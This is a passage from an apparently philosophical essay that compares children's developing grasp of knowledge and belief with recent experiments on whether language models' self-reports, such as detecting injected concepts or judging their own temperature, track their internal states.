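Another possible explanation of the delay is poor memory, which could account for some of the mistakes about the box of sweets. The control with the toy house shows that the children could remember an earlier fact, but a belief may be harder to remember once something has replaced it. In an experiment by Peter Mitchell and Hazel Lacohée, children who posted a picture of sweets when they first saw the box were more likely to remember their mistaken belief. The picture probably wouldn't have helped if they had no concept of belief at all. But memory can't explain why children in the experiment by Rohwer and colleagues said that they knew what was in the box, because the question was about what they knew at that moment.

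Limited language is the obvious explanation for 20-month-olds, who can say very little. Goupil and colleagues note that children begin to talk about mental states only in their third year, and suggest that earlier studies underestimated infants by relying on what children say. This explanation works less well for three-year-olds, who answer "Do you know what is in the box?" correctly in two of the three conditions and so understand the question in some way. Perhaps they take "know" to mean "have an answer" or "have seen". But if they also think of knowledge that way, their errors come from how they understand knowledge as well as how they understand the word.

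The wording of the question could mislead a child in another way. If an adult has just shown her two toys and asks whether she knows which is in the box, she may think he is inviting her to guess. When she has seen no toys, she has nothing to guess, so she says no. Preschool children who claim to know which toy it is seem to be more careful when they have to decide whether to tell someone else. This suggests that they are sensitive to their ignorance even when they say they know, and that the difference between how children act and what they report is not just due to some tasks testing whether they have forgotten where a toy is and others testing whether they ever knew which toy it was.

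Goupil and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from infants' requests for help. They think that infants who communicate their uncertainty must consciously experience it and represent it. But an infant who looks at her parent has learned that doing so makes the right box move forward. The parent can tell from the look that the infant is uncertain, just as anyone can tell from Suzy's answer that she believes the dog is loose. It doesn't follow in either case that the child represents her own state of mind. Turning to someone else instead of giving up may show that the infant knows help is available, rather than that she knows she is ignorant.

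The difference between how children act and what they report is some reason not to count their early sensitivity as knowledge that they don't know. Suppose a four-year-old sincerely says that she knows which toy is in the box but hesitates to tell anyone. If her hesitation showed that she knew she didn't know, she would know this while believing the opposite. It seems better to say that she has a feeling of uncertainty and a false belief about her own knowledge. Proust could accept this description, since a nonconceptual evaluation can conflict with a judgement without contradicting it as another judgement would. Similarly, a stick can look bent to someone who knows that it is straight.

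## Do language models' reports about themselves rest on information about their states?

Young children respond to their own ignorance before they can report it, whereas language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce such reports easily. A model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of human writing. Much of that writing describes people's own thoughts and feelings, and a model can produce similar descriptions whether or not they correspond to anything inside it. So when a model replies "I'm not sure", the first question is whether the reply depends on the model's own state at all. The second is whether the model understands what being unsure is, which was the main question about Suzy.

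### A poem and a temperature

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose that a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state of the model and a causal process links that state to the report. They call the definition lightweight because it doesn't require direct or privileged access.

Comșa and Shanahan first asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem. The reply listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included the claim that Gemini had read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. They conclude that the account most likely imitates what human writers say, so it doesn't count as introspection.

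Their other case concerns a setting called temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. The model gives each possible next word a score, and the probability of choosing a word is proportional to

e^(score / temperature).

If only two words are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the model chooses the higher-scoring word 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 66% at 1.5. Gemini has no direct access to this setting. Comșa and Shanahan asked it to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. The temperature influenced the answer through the sentence. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case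 of introspection, presumably without conscious experience. They compare it to the view that people understand themselves with the same theory of mind they apply to others.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with their own example, in which an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She correctly says that she has a fever, and the fever caused her to say so, but she hasn't introspected, because anybody could have read the thermometer. They therefore count a process as introspection only if it gives privileged self-access, meaning that it is more reliable than any process that an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less.

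They also repeated the temperature task with four models from OpenAI and Google, asking for either a factual sentence or a crazy one. Every model nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the temperature was. In a further test, the models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than a different model that saw the same request and sentence.

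An answer that depends so much on the request carries little information about the temperature, even on the weaker accounts of information. The objection about the fever would apply even if the answers were perfectly accurate, but it concerns introspection rather than knowledge, since the woman does know she has a fever. The definition also makes introspection depend on what outsiders can do. If engineers found an easy way to read some internal state, a model that reported the state would no longer be introspecting, although nothing in the model had changed. Song and colleagues could accept this, because they want a definition that picks out reports worth having, and a report is less valuable if people can easily get the same information without it.

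### Injecting a concept

A model's answer about its temperature relies on text that anyone can read. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoids this problem by changing a model's internal state directly and checking whether the model's reports change too. He works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models he tested.

A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of text. To inject the concept of bread, Lindsey proceeds as follows:

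1. He gives the model the request "Tell me about bread" and records the activations in one layer just before it replies.
2. He subtracts the average activations for the same request about other words. What remains is a pattern associated with bread.
3. In a new conversation, he tells the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into it, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
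4. On some trials, he adds the pattern to the model's activations while it processes the question and answers.

A trial counted as a success if the answer was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. When Lindsey injected nothing, Anthropic's publicly released models made no false claims in 100 trials, though that result is also consistent with their making such claims up to about 3% of the time.

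In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the pattern for "ocean", and the model denied any injected thought but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. The injection had affected the answer without producing a correct report.

An injection might also make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) uses the term "causal bypassing" for cases like this, where an intervention produces an accurate-looking report without involving the internal state. Lindsey tested for this by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers.

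Opus 4.1 therefore resembles the cautious monitor, which missed most cases but gave no false alarms. If the model really never falsely claims to detect an injection under these conditions, each such claim carries the information, in Dretske's sense, that there was one.

In another experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's reply himself. When he then asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model usually called it an accident. But if he had injected the pattern for bread before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intended. Injecting the pattern afterwards did not have this effect. So the answer depended on the model's earlier activations as well as the text of the conversation. Sometimes the model also invented a reason why bread had come to mind, much as the patient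 with the divided brain said he was going to get a Coke.

### Is the metacognitive criterion the conceptual requirement?

Lindsey sets four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness:

- *Accuracy*: the model's description of its state is true.
- *Grounding*: the description depends causally on the state and would change if the state did.
- *Internality*: this dependence does not run through the model's own output, as it does in the temperature case.
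- *Metacognitive representation*: the description comes from an internal representation of the state, and does not just put the state directly into words.

To explain the last criterion, he imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love", then asking what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about" because that is how people answer such questions, then add "love" because of the stimulation. The answer would depend on the state, but nothing in the model would have registered the state before the word appeared.

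Lindsey's first wording of the criterion comes close to the conceptual requirement. His example of a metacognitive representation is a representation of "a thought about love", and representing something as a thought seems to require some concept of a thought. But he then says it is enough for the model to represent one property of its state, such as being unusual in the context. A state could register that property without any concept of a thought, as a dopamine signal may register the gap between a reward and an expectation. He also doesn't require that the model be able to use the representation in many different thoughts, as it could if it had a concept. So the criterion is weaker than the conceptual requirement, although it also requires the model to register its state before or while it produces the report.

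Lindsey says that he does not demonstrate metacognitive representation directly, but he offers indirect evidence. He asks the model *whether* there is an injected thought. An impulse to say "bread" does not by itself produce the answer yes, so something must respond to the presence of the impulse. This seems to rule out the simplest version of the example about love, but not much more. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel 2026) describes a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a rule could detect injections reliably without representing anything as a thought. Lindsey also suggests that the models may be using a mechanism that detects anomalies.

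### Detecting that, but not what

If such a mechanism exists, it may not register which concept caused the anomaly. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large models whose internals outside researchers can inspect. One of them, Qwen, reported an injection in up to 54% of its usable answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it named "apple" about three-quarters of the time, whatever the experimenters had injected.

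Two further results suggest that detecting an injection and naming its content are separate processes. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began to answer, the model detected about as many injections but mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. Right guesses also tended to come later in the answer than wrong ones. This is probably because an injected pattern for bread makes a model more likely to talk about bread, so the word eventually appears if the injection continues for long enough. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) likewise finds that models detect and identify injected concepts by largely different mechanisms.

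Dretske proposed that introspection tells people what they think but not that they think it. These models show nearly the opposite pattern, since they detect that something has happened but often fail to identify what it was. Naming the right concept is also limited evidence of introspection, because the injection can make a model produce the name without detecting anything.

Lederman and Mahowald's other controls raise a doubt about detection itself. At many layers, injections made Qwen as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought as that it had received one itself. Its answers at those layers are weak evidence that it was reporting its own state in particular, as a first-person thought would require. At other layers, Qwen more often claimed injections of its own, and Lederman and Mahowald base their case on these. But even at one of these layers, an injection made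 Qwen claim, in 29% of its usable answers, to feel as though it had hands.

### The three-way test

Singh and colleagues argue that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. Passing must require privileged access, so cues in the input can't be enough. The model must also use what they call second-order computation, in which its report comes from representations about its other representations. The second condition is closer to strict metarepresentation than Lindsey's criterion is, because it requires the model to represent a hidden state (a state inside the model) *as* a hidden state.

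Several of these papers respond to a 2024 report by Binder and colleagues that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access, but point out that the model could work out the answer it would give and base its prediction on that, without representing any of its own states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed, since other experiments found no such advantage.

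The first kind of experiment that Singh and colleagues re-examine does not even establish privileged access. In one example, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to the activations they produced in a model. They then showed the model some sentences labelled by group and asked it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did this as well as the model, using only the representations of the words from before the model had processed them. When they based the labels on a direction in the activations that no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

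They accept that Lindsey's experiment requires privileged access, but they doubt that the models detect the injections themselves. In his trials, the model's state is unusual exactly when somebody has injected a concept, so an accurate answer doesn't show whether the model is responding to the injection or to the unusualness of its state. Finding out requires a case in which only one of these is present, as with the child learning the word "water".

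Singh and colleagues therefore added "gaslight" trials, in which they made no injection and instead told the model in the written prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept and related everything to it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both given answers like Claude's in the original task, often classified these trials as injections when the only other option was that nothing unusual had happened. This alone proves little, because neither option was quite right. But the models still failed to tell the two interventions apart when they could also answer that the text was responsible.

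This is good evidence that, when misleading prompts are among the possibilities, these models' reports do not carry the information that somebody has injected a concept. It is weaker evidence that the models lack information about their own states. A man can know that he feels anxious without being able to tell whether a pill or an electric shock is the cause. Singh and colleagues grant a similar point in a note, saying that a genuine monitor might represent its states without tracking where they came from. Conversely, a model could pass their test by recognizing some superficial mark of an injection. They conclude only that current evidence is insufficient, not that the models can't introspect. They could not test Claude because outside researchers have no access to its activations.

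### A reply from the mechanism

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection rather than an alternative to it. They count the detection as introspective access if the anomaly is internal, the report depends on the anomaly, and the report is not just a direct translation of it.

Zou and colleagues designed a harder task to answer some of the objections. The text contains ten labelled words, and the experimenters either inject a concept at one of them or do nothing. The model must give the label of the affected word or answer "none". A general tendency to say yes wouldn't help it choose between ten positions, and only the first thing it produces is scored, so it can't learn the answer from its own output. Averaged across six versions of the labels, three fairly small models found the right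 position in 54%, 44% and 66% of trials, where guessing among the positions would give 10%. These figures are for concepts chosen because the models did well on them in earlier trials. The models also made more false claims of a change than Claude did. With one version of the labels, Llama claimed a change in 87% of the trials where nothing was injected.

Zou and colleagues also traced these answers to small groups of attention heads, components that carry information between different places in the text. Some, which they call gate heads, influence whether the model reports a change, and others, called router heads, influence which position it names. If the experimenters reset the gate heads to the values they would have had without an injection, the model tends to answer "none", even when the router heads still supply the position. So a model can contain accurate information about where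 its state has changed and give an answer that doesn't reflect it.

Singh and colleagues could reply that a fire-alarm panel also shows which room the smoke is in, and that a fault in the panel can stop the alarm while the wires still carry the signal. One result from Zou and colleagues bears on the gaslight condition. When they put the concept's name into the text and injected nothing, the models rarely picked out its position. The models' reports therefore seem to respond to something more specific than an odd word in the input, though a single word is a much weaker prompt for a false report than an instruction to be obsessed. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether "introspection" should cover detecting a change in one's state without representing it as a state of oneself.

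### Preferences and pain

Nobody injects concepts into models in ordinary use, so these experiments may show little about how models report states that arise normally. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that the two kinds of report are connected, because in models trained for the task, components that help to report injected signals also help, to a moderate degree, to report naturally occurring ones.

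Preferences are more like the mental states that people report. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained two models to choose between things such as flats and refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people. The researchers based each person's example choices on random weights for five features (price might be one), which they never showed the models. When asked in a separate conversation how heavily they weighed each feature, the models gave answers that correlated at about 0.5 with the weights their choices revealed. They couldn't have got these answers from common sense, because the weights were random, or from reading their own choices, because those were in other conversations. But training may have given them a stored fact about each set of preferences, which they could report without monitoring any decision.

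*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) examines a similar case by estimating how much different parts of a model contribute to its choices and to its reports. The two sets of contributions were more alike in models that reported accurately than in models that didn't. This is some reason to think that accurate reports draw on whatever produces the choices rather than on a separate description of it. However, the preferences belonged to fictitious characters, so it isn't obvious that the models were reporting their own preferences.

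In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), experimenters injected what they call a pain state into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour and was still detectable at the point where the model forms its answer. The experimenters could also train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, no way of asking produced more reports of the state than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. The model had information about the state and the words to report it, and lacked only a working connection between them. These results do not show that the model felt anything, and Lindsey likewise advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from his own results.

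### Does fluency amount to having the concepts?

A model can use "believe" correctly in indefinitely many sentences. It can explain that Smith will look for the ball where he left it, and say what is wrong with Moore's sentence about the rain. Since a concept can be used in many different thoughts, this looks like good evidence that the model has the concept of belief. Lindsey suggests that training on human text may give a model a basic theory of mind, because representing what a character in a story thinks helps to predict what the character will do or say. The same ability might later help the model produce reports in the voice of the assistant it plays. On this account, models acquire the concept of belief much as Jones's companions did in Sellars's story, by explaining the behaviour of others.

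The opposite answer is that a model has only learned how people use the words. Comșa and Shanahan point out that a model can imitate introspection with the same mechanisms it uses for any other text, and they think such reports are best understood as role play. Gemini's claim to have read its poem aloud fits this description. But a system could have a concept and still misapply it to itself, so the claim is not strong evidence that Gemini lacks the concept of reading aloud. George understands belief as well as anyone, yet he would make this kind of mistake about his own beliefs.

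Which answer is right depends partly on what having a concept requires. If having the concept of belief means being able to reason about what others believe and why they may be wrong, models have a better claim to it than three-year-olds. But Dretske's account requires that something in the model respond selectively to beliefs, whether Smith's or its own, and correct sentences about Smith don't show that anything does. Singh and colleagues suggest better evidence that a model represents its own processing. The supposed representation should respond to many kinds of abnormal processing, but not to a superficial cue when the abnormality is missing. The model should also use it for other purposes, such as expressing doubt or controlling what it does next.

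If fluency does bring understanding, language models may be developing in the reverse order from a child who begins with "bel", a reliable label she doesn't yet understand. The models can already say a great deal about what belief is, but their use of "I believe" may still have little connection with any state of their own.
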